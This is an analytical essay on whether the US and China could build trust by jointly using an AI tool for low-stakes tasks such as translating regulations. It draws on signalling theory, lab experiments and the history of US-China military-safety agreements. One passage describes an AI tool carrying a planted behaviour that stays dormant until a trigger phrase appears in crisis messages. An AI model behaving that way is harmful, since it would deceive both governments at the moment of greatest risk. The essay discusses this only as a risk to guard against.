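# Confidence-building through low-stakes joint use of AI between the United States and China

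## What low-stakes joint use of AI would mean

The United States and China develop the world's most advanced AI systems. Each treats the other as its main competitor in the field, but they share some of the dangers. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a line for warnings about AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. Low-stakes joint use would go further by having both countries rely on the same AI system for a modest task where errors would do little harm. They would do so in the hope that a good record would justify relying on the system, and perhaps on each other, for something that matters more. It is an open question whether two rivals that do not trust each other could build reliance this way.

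Starting with an easy subject is common diplomatic advice. When President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026, George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that an easy subject would produce results, and that results "can also build more mutual trust" (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He was referring to farm trade, and he put AI among the contentious subjects. Anyone who proposes a shared AI system is therefore looking for an easy area within a contentious subject.

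Some Chinese officials may also think that the plan has its steps in the wrong order. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy writes that in Western security thinking, rules and transparency build trust gradually, while in Chinese diplomacy trust more often has to come first (Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*). On this account, cooperation on sensitive technology without trust seems not worth the risk. This is a broad generalisation in an opinion essay, and Xiao still recommends limited cooperation to reduce miscalculations, without promising that trust will follow.

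### The rivalry

A shared AI tool would need chips, which are subject to a dispute over export controls. Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best chip, is the most advanced one that Chinese buyers can get under American licences, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department also moved against Chinese firms that rent computing power in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China's commerce ministry replied that the rules violated understandings between the two presidents. It has not retaliated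 so far, and on 24 November it extended a pause on its own export curbs for gallium and other minerals. Chip controls stayed out of the September talks on AI, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Even so, the dispute would probably affect a large shared model, though a small one on ordinary hardware might avoid it.

The controls are part of a race for AI leadership that has no agreed end point. Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the implicit answer seems to be "the larger, the better". This makes joint use harder, because there is no point at which American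 officials could stop worrying that a common project helps China. Accusations of AI theft add to the suspicion, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

The two governments also disagree about AI governance. China's foreign ministry wants an international system that gives the United Nations a central role, as its spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated on 28 September (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The disagreement predates the present talks. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), Noelle Camp and Michael Bachman of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found that the two countries' policy statements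 diverged on the UN's role and on the values that AI rules should reflect.

### Definitions

A confidence-building measure is an agreed step, such as a notification or an exchange of information, meant to reduce fear of attack or bad faith without limiting weapons or capabilities. A familiar example is a hotline, which lets each side call the other before acting on a mistake and requires neither to give up any missiles.

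Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. In Track I talks, officials speak for their governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend in a private capacity alongside experts from outside government. Track II talks include no current officials, only people such as academics, former officials and engineers. Camp and Bachman wanted more scientists and technical experts in Track 1.5 and Track II meetings, since they are most likely to spot a technical problem and know what to do about it. Unofficial experts can say things that would embarrass a ministry if an official said them, but they cannot make commitments on its behalf.

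A task is low-stakes if a wrong or manipulated answer would do little damage and people could notice and undo it. Small errors can accumulate for years if nobody notices them, and noticing an error immediately does not help if the error has already set off an alert. Because the stakes depend on the task, using a translation program can be low-stakes for a published regulation, which staff have time to check, but high-stakes for a warning about an incident in progress.

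Cooperation can be low in political sensitivity but still high-stakes. Xiao recommends cooperation in areas "relatively low in political sensitivity yet high in global public relevance", such as communication channels for times of crisis. A crisis channel may be easy to agree on because neither side gives up any capability, but an error on it could be a disaster.

Joint use means that both countries rely on the same AI system, in a version both have agreed on, for an agreed task. This system is the shared AI tool. Discussing AI does not count as joint use, and neither does each country using its own system. It also does not count if companies in both countries download the same open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that anyone can run a private copy) without either government agreeing to anything or depending on the result.

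### Five forms of cooperation

Cooperation on AI between the two governments can take five forms, from least to most demanding: talking, making declarations, notifying each other, testing AI systems together and using them together.

Talks require little more than time and a willingness to listen to the other side. In September 2026 the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultations, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024, outside those consultations.

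A declaration adds a public commitment, and a government that breaks one does some harm to its reputation. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". It is hard to say how much harm breaking this promise would do. According to VOA, the promise appears in no written statement from the talks, and Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it.

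Notifying requires a government to tell its rival quickly about something it would often prefer to hide. The incident channel, the bilateral line for warnings about serious AI incidents, is an example, though on 10 November Bessent still described the two countries as establishing it. Public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

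In joint testing, engineers from both countries would test the same model, using an agreed method and sharing the results. Each side would reveal something about how it tests, and one side might have to reveal something about its model. There seems to be no public example of this. The closest is a plan to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", which Bessent described to the National Committee on US-China Relations, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each government could exchange practices this way and still test its own models alone.

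Joint use would require each side to rely on the output of a system that the other side might understand better or might have altered. There is no known case of the two governments doing this on any task, however small. The public agreements of autumn 2026 cover a dialogue, a warning line and a principle about military decisions, but none provides for a shared system.

Experts who want more cooperation also mostly stop short of proposing joint use. Before the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution proposed three steps in an interview with his colleague Ryan Hass (Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*): nonbinding safety guidelines for deploying advanced models, limited sharing of information about attempted misuse (for example, the prompts that attackers had tried), and an emergency hotline. None of this, he said, requires "broad trust". Xiao's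 suggestions overlap with his: exchanges about system failures and accidents, baseline safety principles, technical discussions of misuse, crisis communication, and risk notification through multilateral bodies. All of these steps involve talking, declaring or notifying. Chan, an American specialist, and Xiao, a Chinese one, were both looking for steps that could survive deep distrust, and neither proposed testing a model together or sharing one.

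That could mean that joint use is a bad idea, that it should come late, or that it should start with less sensitive tasks. The order above holds only when the subject matter is equally sensitive. A government gives away far more by admitting to its rival that its best model has escaped control than by letting both sides use the same program on public documents. The case for low-stakes joint use rests on this difference. It holds that even the most demanding form of cooperation becomes bearable if the task is small enough, but it leaves open which tasks qualify.

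### Four things a state might come to trust

Xiao notes that people who discuss AI governance speak of trust in machines, in human-machine collaboration, and in the people who design and deploy AI. The division is slightly different for a shared tool, with two kinds of trust in the other country and two in the tool.

Trusting the other government's intentions means believing that its leaders mean to keep the agreement and are not using it as cover. Trusting its officials and procedures means believing that they can carry out what the leaders intend. A government can deserve the first kind of trust but not the second. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and in China several agencies share the oversight, some of them without enough technical capacity, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* describes. Either government could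 sincerely promise to warn the other and then fail to do so because nobody had told it about the incident.

Trust in the tool's competence is the belief that it does the task well. Trust in its freedom from tampering is the belief that nobody has planted a hidden behaviour during training, slipped something into an update or secretly copied what users type. A competent tool can still be compromised, and a saboteur would want it to work well so that people keep using it.

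Suppose the two governments choose one AI system to translate each other's published AI regulations. Each side runs the agreed version on its own machines. For a year, bilingual staff in both capitals check a sample of the output and find few mistakes, none of them serious.

The two sides now have good evidence that the AI can translate regulations competently. They have much less evidence that it can translate hurried messages about an accident, which read nothing like a regulation. They have learned very little about tampering, because a planted behaviour could stay dormant until a particular phrase appeared, and that phrase might occur in crisis messages but never in a regulation. They know that the clerks on the other side return corrections on time, but those clerks may never work on the incident channel. They have learned next to nothing about intentions, because a hostile government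 would lose nothing by translating public documents honestly and so would behave just as a friendly one would.

A failure in joint use would be just as hard to interpret. In September 2026 the White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's term for AI, "super intelligence", while China's State Council wrote of "AI incidents". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both texts. A translation system that rendered the American phrase literally into Chinese might lead a reader to think the channel covered only machines far beyond human ability. A checker in Beijing could not tell from the translated sentence alone whether the model was weak, whether it had faithfully translated the American wording, or whether somebody wanted the channel to look narrower than it was.

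## How small steps could build trust between rivals

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed the best-known method for rivals to overcome mistrust in small steps, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, or GRIT. Osgood saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side's threats provoked equally threatening replies, and he wanted to reverse it.

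Under GRIT, one state makes a small conciliatory move without waiting for an agreement. *Escalation or Reconciliation*, a Peace Magazine article that suggests the method for Ukraine, says the state announces the move in advance. If the rival reciprocates, the next move can carry more risk. If the rival does nothing, the state has lost little and can stop. The moves should also be of different kinds. Acting alone may be less naive than it sounds. *Unilateral Initiatives*, an article on the strategy, opens by noting that governments had also built up their arsenals by acting alone, each arming in response to what it knew or suspected about the other.

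The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought that President John F. Kennedy had tested something like GRIT in 1963. That June, Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and later that month the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The initiatives then tapered off. Etzioni wrote that this happened because Western hopes for further measures had risen higher than the administration was comfortable with, allies (above all West Germany) objected, and an election was approaching. He did not blame Soviet cheating.

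This is encouraging, but it is only one case. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few months earlier, and they might have wanted a test ban anyway. The treaty also allowed underground tests, so neither side had to stop developing weapons, and a government with hostile plans could have signed it too. *Unilateral Initiatives* calls the approach "A Strategy in Search of a Theory" in its subtitle. Osgood explained what a state should do, but he said less about what its rival could reasonably conclude from it.

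### Costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed a theory of trust between states in a 2000 article and his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. It addresses the security dilemma, in which states that mean no harm arm themselves because they are unsure of each other's intentions, and so make each other less secure. Kydd defined trust as the probability that the other state is benign. A benign state prefers to return cooperation, while a hostile state prefers to exploit it.

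The model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) uses simple payoffs. When both states cooperate, a benign state gets 2 points and a hostile one gets 1. A benign state that cheats a cooperating partner gets 1, and a hostile one gets 2. Either type loses 1 if it cooperates and is cheated, and both states get 0 if neither cooperates. Only the hostile type therefore does better by cheating a cooperating partner than by cooperating with it.

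A benign state must decide once whether to cooperate with a partner that may be benign or hostile. Its trust, t, is the probability it assigns to the partner being benign. It expects a benign partner to cooperate and a hostile one to cheat. If it cooperates, it gains 2 points with probability t and otherwise loses 1 point. If it refuses, it gains 1 point with probability t and otherwise gains nothing. Cooperating is therefore the better choice when t is above one half.

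In general, a state should cooperate when its trust exceeds L / (L + G), where L is what it loses if the partner cheats and G is what it gains by returning cooperation rather than exploiting it. If both are 1, the state needs trust above 0.5. If inspections or backups cut the possible loss to 0.1, that threshold falls to about 0.09. So two governments with very little trust in each other could still share a tool for a minor task.

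If the states chose only once, they would learn nothing about each other in time to use it, so Kydd had them meet twice. The second meeting has the payoffs above, and the first has the same payoffs multiplied by a factor α, so α = 0.2 means the first issue matters a fifth as much as the second. Each state sees what the other did in the first meeting before choosing again.

A hostile state can pretend to be benign by cooperating in the first meeting, then cheat in the second. Suppose that benign states cooperate at first and other hostile states cheat. Pretending then lowers the state's first-meeting score by α whoever the partner is, because it gets α instead of 2α against a benign partner and loses α instead of getting nothing against a hostile one. In the second meeting, it can gain 2 points by betraying a benign partner, which would have been on guard if the state had cheated at once.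 It meets a benign partner with probability t, so the expected gain from betrayal is 2t, and pretending is worthwhile whenever α is smaller than 2t.

A benign state also will not cooperate if the first issue is too important. Let α be the importance of the first issue relative to the second. With these payoffs, the upper limit on α is 2t / (1 − 2t) when trust, t, is below one half. If trust is one third, α must be between two thirds and 2. If trust is 0.1, α must be between 0.20 and 0.25. Only benign states cooperate within these ranges, so cooperating on the first issue shows the partner that a state is benign.

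Such a range of stakes exists at any level of trust above zero, and Kydd concluded that benign states can always reassure each other if they choose the right stakes. He was replying to offensive realists, who hold that states can never learn each other's intentions and must assume the worst. They argue that any step safe enough to take is also easy enough to fake. Kydd's reply holds in theory, but the range is very narrow when trust is low, and a real government would have to choose stakes within it without knowing exactly how much its rival stands to gain from cheating.

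The model suggests that the simplest version of low-stakes joint use would probably build little trust. Translating published regulations matters very little compared with handling an alert about a runaway AI system, so α, the relative importance of the smaller task, is close to zero and probably below the useful range. Making the task more dangerous would be a poor solution. The two governments could instead keep the task harmless and ask each other for things that a government planning to cheat would be reluctant to provide, such as full access to the logs or a prompt report of an embarrassing failure. Each side would then learn more about the other's intentions from its conduct.

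The model also assumes that a state's type and strength stay the same between the two meetings. A state that expects to be stronger later has an extra reason to behave well now and wait. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that shifting power makes it harder to send credible signals, although later models suggest reassurance remains possible. Shifting power is a serious complication in AI, where the lead may change within months.

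### What a run of kept promises proves

Real steps are rarely as clean as those in the model, where a well-chosen first step reveals everything. Usually a cheat might cooperate or might not. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which belief should then change. Let p be the belief, before the step, that the partner is trustworthy, and let c be the probability that an untrustworthy partner would cooperate anyway. If a trustworthy partner always cooperates, the belief after a cooperative step is

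p / (p + (1 − p) × c)

Suppose that p, a government's initial estimate of the probability that its rival is trustworthy, is 0.5. Suppose also that a trustworthy rival would always take a low-stakes cooperative step, while a cheat would take it with probability 0.9. After one such step, the estimate rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.45), or about 0.53. A cheat would take ten independent steps with probability 0.9 to the tenth power, about 0.35, so ten steps raise the estimate to about 0.74. One higher-stakes step that a cheat would take with probability 0.3 raises it to about 0.77. The government would need twelve low-stakes steps to learn more than it learns from this single higher-stakes one.

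The result also depends on initial trust. Few officials in Washington or Beijing would start out thinking the other side is as likely to be trustworthy as not. If p is 0.1, the ten low-stakes steps raise that estimate to about 0.24 and the high-stakes step raises it to about 0.27, so both governments would still think they were probably dealing with a cheat.

The calculation overstates how much trust ten low-stakes steps would build, because it treats each step as a separate decision. A government that has decided to look trustworthy will probably behave well every time. If it makes that decision once, at the start, with a probability of 0.9, ten steps provide no more evidence than one, and the belief that it is trustworthy stays at 0.53.

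A patient cheat may cooperate on every low-stakes step so that its partner will trust it with something valuable later. In that case c, the chance that a cheat cooperates on any one step, is 1, and the formula gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The estimated chance that the partner is trustworthy stays at 0.5 after ten steps or a thousand, because both kinds of partner would produce the same spotless record.

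Honest mistakes can make a trustworthy government look like a cheat. Suppose a trustworthy government misses 5% of its promised steps because of confusion or understaffing, and a cheat misses 10%. If a partner starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the other government is trustworthy, nine completed steps and one missed one would lower that estimate to about 45%. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on how to report and explain failures, though a cheat could also give a convincing explanation.

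### Letting the stakes grow

A rival that cooperates at first in order to cheat later is a problem only if it gains by waiting. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) models partners who decide together how much is at stake between them, while each decides alone, over time, whether to cooperate or betray. In the best equilibria, the partners generally start small and let the stakes grow, and good partners are quickly separated from those inclined to betray. Good partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were at first. A companion paper, *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999), lets the partners revise their plan and finds that a strong condition on such revisions leads to a single equilibrium, in which they also start small.

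A cheat may reveal itself while there is still little to steal. Waiting would let it steal more, but it would get the gain later and its partner might betray it first. If a cheat values a gain next year at 10% less than the same gain today, it has no reason to wait when the stakes grow by less than about 11% a year. The summary of an American research grant on Grantome applies this idea to arms control. Countries usually reduce arms in phases, because a huge agreement made quickly would be disastrous for the country that kept its word if the other one cheated.

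States may be patient enough to cooperate on small projects while planning to cheat on larger ones, and some prizes in AI may be too large for raising the stakes slowly to be practical. A government that expects a decisive advantage in three years will not reveal its intentions by cheating on a translation program. Jumping suddenly from a trivial task to a vital one is therefore the worst schedule for exposing a cheat.

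In *Building rational cooperation* (2006), the economists James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson examined the same danger using a prisoners' dilemma played twice. In this game, each player earns more by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Andreoni and Samuelson kept the total money at stake fixed and varied how much of it came in the second round. Their model assumes that many people like to cooperate if they expect others to do so. In the model, a larger second round encourages cooperation in the first, partly because each player wants to look cooperative. But once the second round grows past a certain point, players who both cooperated in the first become more likely to cheat each other in the second.

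Players earned the most when the second round was worth one and a half to two times as much as the first. Later, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, let players divide the stakes themselves. The players learned to start small on their own, and they gained more from it than players did when the experimenters imposed the same division. If this holds for governments, Washington and Beijing should choose the order of tasks together instead of accepting a schedule from one side or from outside experts. The ratio is harder to apply because nobody has a scale for comparing the value of a crisis message with that of a translated regulation, though the crisis message is surely worth more than twice as much.

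### Laboratory tests

*One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) is the best direct test of gradualism. The experiment put 256 subjects into groups of four. In each period, every member chose whether to contribute a set stake, which ranged from 2 to 14 units, and the group succeeded only if all four contributed. Some groups faced the high stake from the beginning, some started low and then jumped to it, and others climbed to it gradually.

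Of the groups that climbed gradually, 61.1% coordinated successfully, compared with 33.3% of those that jumped and 16.7% of those that started high. These differences are large, but the 256 participants formed only 64 groups. The jumping groups are the most useful comparison for joint use. A few easy periods together helped them, but they still did much worse at the high stake than the groups that also went through the steps in between.

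When the subjects moved on to new partners, the advantage faded. They had apparently learned more about the people in their group than about people in general. For governments, this would mean that confidence between two teams of officials might disappear when one team changes.

Nobody in this game could profit by exploiting the others. Subjects who held back did so because they feared that others would, so the experiment shows that gradual steps can overcome nervousness among people who all want the same result. It cannot show that gradual steps expose a partner with bad intentions, and many officials in Washington and Beijing think they are facing such a partner.

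Yoder and Haynes did include hostile players. They had 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates at Purdue University, play Kydd's two-round game for money, which produced 8,046 observations. A computer randomly made each player benign or hostile and told the players whether their partner had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being benign. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents for a correct answer.

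The results went in the direction Kydd expected. Benign players made up about half of all players. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, they sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals, and when it was worth twice as much, they sent nearly 85%. Cooperation with little at stake was therefore weak evidence that a player was benign, and players rightly treated it that way. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first had been moderately important.

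Even so, benign pairs cooperated much less than the model implies. Their best rate was just over 40% across all levels of trust and 54% when initial trust was high. When initial trust was low, they failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at the middling stakes that should have suited them. Some of this was due to excessive suspicion. Benign players who refused to cooperate when cooperating would have benefited them guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Kydd thought that initial distrust need not prevent reassurance, but in the laboratory it made reassurance harder.

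Yoder and Haynes argue that policymakers are probably more rational and experienced than students, so if students follow the basic pattern, policymakers should too. On that view, the low rates of cooperation are less certain to carry over, since experts might do better. That is a fair point about reasoning ability, but the students also had an easier problem than governments do. They knew the payoffs, the exact odds that a partner was benign, and precisely what the partner had done, all of which governments have to guess.

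The students were also strangers who risked about a dollar and met a new partner in the next game. The United States and China have decades of grievances and must answer to allies and domestic critics. Within either government, a ministry might cooperate while an intelligence agency does the opposite, and the other side would struggle to tell which represented the state. The experiments therefore give some support to gradual steps and to the claim that signals are more believable when sending them takes a greater sacrifice, but they give little indication of how large the effect would be between these two governments.

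### Trust or self-interest

Many people who want the two countries to cooperate would not make cooperation depend on trust. Shortly before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that "mutual trust is not a prerequisite" for serious discussions about slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Both governments need only understand how bad it would be to lose control of such systems. China's Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an uncontrolled AI that caused chaos across the country would threaten that. The think tank suspects that Beijing worries less about its own laboratories than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model.

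It proposed an emergency line, an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat", a regular working group and a joint statement by the two presidents. It also wanted both countries to declare that research on keeping AI under control should be public. This proposal best shows how rivals can cooperate without trust. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might benefit even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers could build the findings into models that people download worldwide. Under Kydd's rule, the proposal requires almost no trust because the United States would lose almost nothing if China cheated.

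The think tank's claim covers talks, which carry little risk, but most cooperation carries more. An agreement to slow down AI development would give a government that secretly kept going a chance to take the lead, so each side would need inspections, trust or both. Even if two governments both want to avoid a disaster, each may prefer to hide its own near misses. Anyone can see whether research has been published, but not whether an accident has gone unreported.

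Chinese state media seem to want evidence of good faith first. Before the talks, China Central Television published conditions that the Center for American Progress reads as a signal from Beijing. One was that the United States should prove that any rules bind its own companies before it asks China to restrict anything, which amounts to a request for a costly signal. The think tank replies that much of this is already happening, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits of advanced models from 2028. But these are actions by states, not by the federal government, which would sign any agreement. Beijing could learn from them that American institutions are able to restrain a company, but not much about the Trump administration's intentions.

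Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and recommends "incremental trust-building through practical cooperation." The two countries could compare how they evaluate AI safety, run joint or parallel exercises in which a system fails, and agree on terms. Experts would get to know one another and uncertainty would fall, which might restore enough trust to manage shared risks despite continuing political differences. Xiao cites Cold War hotlines and arms control agreements as precedents.

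Self-interest alone does not solve one problem Xiao raises, which is that the other side may mistake an AI malfunction for an attack. Suppose a faulty American system disrupts a Chinese network and Washington calls to say it was an accident. Even if both governments want to avoid escalation, Beijing still has to decide whether to believe the message, which is weak evidence because an attacker would say the same thing. Beijing's decision will therefore depend on what it already thought of the people calling.

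Xiao is more cautious in the essay on distrust, calling "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic and hoping instead for a shared understanding of risk. The two essays are partly compatible, because Chinese officials could learn from an exercise that their American counterparts fear the same failure. They would then know something useful about American interests, even if they learned nothing about American honesty.

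A hostile government could take part in most of Xiao's exchanges at little risk, so by Kydd's logic the exchanges would do little to identify one. They could do much more to show whether the other side's officials are able to keep a promise, because a badly organised office cannot easily pretend to be well organised. Suppose a poorly run office would answer a test message on time only 60% of the time, while a well-run one always would. Starting from even odds, ten prompt replies in a row would raise the belief that the office is well run to above 0.99. But the same replies might come from a government that plans to lie in a real emergency.

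## What earlier small steps between Washington and Beijing led to

Washington and Beijing have tried modest, practical cooperation since 1979, in fields as different as naval safety and birth defects. The record shows which agreements grew, which ones a government dropped, and what was going on at the time. It cannot show whether either government is benign in Kydd's sense, because real states never reveal their type as players do at the end of the game.

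### Safety at sea

In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent aircraft carriers. A Chinese naval officer later asked Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded American forces in the Pacific when the crisis peaked, what had been on his mind. Prueher answered, "I remember wishing I had your telephone number", according to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 report *U.S.-China Military Contacts*.

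In January 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing. It committed the two militaries to meet and discuss safety at sea and in the air. The Congressional Research Service described it as an agreement to "talk about talking" because it had no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave and no arrangement for contact during a crisis.

The talks grew slowly. The two navies took eight years to hold their first joint exercise under the agreement, a search-and-rescue drill in autumn 2006, and the next year they held no meetings at all. When they met again in Qingdao in February 2008, the Chinese side wanted to discuss policy differences and plan exercises, while the Americans wanted to discuss only safety. In October 2010 American officers complained about several dangerous manoeuvres by Chinese ships and aircraft. The Chinese officers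 would not accept that an accident was possible. In their view, American surveillance created the risk, so any collision would be the Americans' fault.

The two sides already understood each other quite well, so there was a limit to what more talking could do. China claims the right to refuse foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which reaches 200 nautical miles from the coast. The United States holds that its ships and aircraft may pass through. Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official, called the 1998 agreement a successful confidence-building measure in 2000. By 2009 he thought it was of limited use, because China cared more about stopping American reconnaissance than about the agreement. Kurt Campbell, who had also handled Asia policy at the Pentagon, wrote in 2014 that Chinese strategists deter opponents by keeping them uncertain. If he was right, Beijing loses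 a little deterrence whenever a surveillance crew feels safe, and following the agreement meant giving up something China valued.

The two militaries tried a more ambitious approach in November 2014, three months after a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American patrol plane, by signing two memoranda. One set rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, and its preamble traces it to a discussion between Presidents Obama and Xi in June 2013 (Department of Defense, *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior*, 2014). The other covered notification of major military activities. Zhou Bo, a fellow of China's Academy of Military Science, wrote that the two militaries had never before concluded confidence-building measures, evidently not counting the 1998 agreement (*A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, 2015).

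The Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) comes close to the gradual schedules that theorists recommend. It commits the two sides to increase notifications "in a reciprocal, incremental manner" by adding annexes. The first two annexes required little. Under one, each side would brief the other on defence white papers and similar publications, sometimes before their release. Under the other, each could invite observers to its exercises, with at least eight weeks' notice. Colonels would meet every year to compare lists of the notifications each side had sent and write a joint assessment.

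The arrangement was entirely voluntary, and either side could leave by writing a letter. It rested on the premise, described in the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative's *In Confidence*, that adversaries who know more about each other's military intentions are more likely to avoid dangerous misperceptions. The approach worked for a year. In September 2015, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments added annexes on encounters between aircraft and on communication in a crisis. No further annex seems to have followed.

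Behaviour in the air did not keep improving. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The Pentagon is an interested party, and China blames the American flights. The timing weakens the case that the talks restrained pilots, because the count begins in autumn 2021 and the two sides were still holding maritime talks that December. No collision between the two militaries is known to have killed anyone since 2001, though nobody can say how much of that is due to the meetings.

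### Talks that stop and start again

Beijing has often shown displeasure by suspending or skipping meetings. The Chinese military suspended exchanges after Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan in October 2008 and again in January 2010. In December 2020 American officers waited for the Chinese side to join a three-day video conference on maritime safety, but it never did (The Diplomat, 2020). Admiral Phil Davidson, then head of U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, cited this as another example of China failing to honour its agreements.

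The longest break came in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Beijing cancelled talks between theatre commanders, defence policy talks and maritime meetings, which the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi’s Taiwan trip* described as stabilisers for the wider relationship. Beijing also suspended cooperation on climate change, drug trafficking, cross-border crime and the return of illegal migrants. Low political sensitivity did not protect a subject once a government wanted something to withhold. Drug enforcement, for example, has little to do with Taiwan, which is presumably why suspending cooperation on it sent a message.

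The maritime working group met in Honolulu in April 2024, 28 months after its previous session, according to Clark's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. It was the third military channel to reopen since November 2023, according to Defense News' *US restarts third set of military-to-military talks with China* (2024). The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command reported that officers reviewed incidents since the last session and discussed how to keep carrying out the 2014 rules of behaviour, so those rules had survived the break. A full annual meeting followed in November 2024, and the two sides met again in Hawaii in November 2025. Beijing called the 2025 talks "frank and constructive", according to Ships & Ports' *US, China Hold Maritime Security Talks in Hawaii*.

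The 1998 agreement has lasted in the sense that both governments keep returning to it, partly because it requires little of them. Beijing loses almost nothing by cancelling a meeting, and resuming it can then count as a concession. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Chinese military used the timing of resumptions as leverage. A shared AI tool would be open to the same tactic unless the government that switched it off lost something by doing so.

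### Crisis calls

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing at a Chinese base. China held the American plane's 24 crew members for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*.

Prueher, who had once wished for a telephone number, was by then the American ambassador in Beijing. He heard about the collision early on a Sunday morning and immediately asked for a meeting at the foreign ministry, but found nobody there. An assistant minister received him at seven that evening, almost 12 hours after the collision. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who helped manage the crisis, tells the story in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an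 oral history. Johnson later heard that most of China's senior leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day.

Much of what Johnson describes looks like weak organisation rather than bad faith. The foreign ministry promised access to the crew on the second day, but officers on Hainan refused until late on the third. China's embassy in Washington did not know what Beijing was doing. When President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America, the negotiations almost stopped because the leadership had not delegated them to anyone. Johnson's colleagues eventually accepted that the Chinese base might not have been monitoring the international emergency frequency, so the American pilot could have sent his distress call correctly without anyone hearing it. Johnson was negotiating for the American side against the people he describes.

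At a Pentagon briefing that month, a journalist asked whether the 1998 agreement provided for a joint investigation of such an incident (Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2001)). It provided only for meetings. The two governments had also set up a presidential hotline in 1998. According to the Congressional Research Service, the crisis exposed the limits of the hotline, the maritime talks and personal ties between officers.

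Washington then spent years asking for a line between the two defence ministries. It made a formal proposal in February 2004, and Beijing signed an agreement four years later. The line's first operational use, in May 2008, was low-stakes. Admiral Timothy Keating, Prueher's successor in the Pacific, called a Chinese general about two American transport planes bringing earthquake relief to Sichuan. Ten months later, Chinese vessels harassed American surveillance ships in the Yellow Sea and the South China Sea, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates said he had not used the line. The successful relief call had evidently not made the line an obvious choice during a confrontation. In 2011 the Chinese military agreed that it would actually use the line, and from 2013 defence chiefs were holding routine calls on it.

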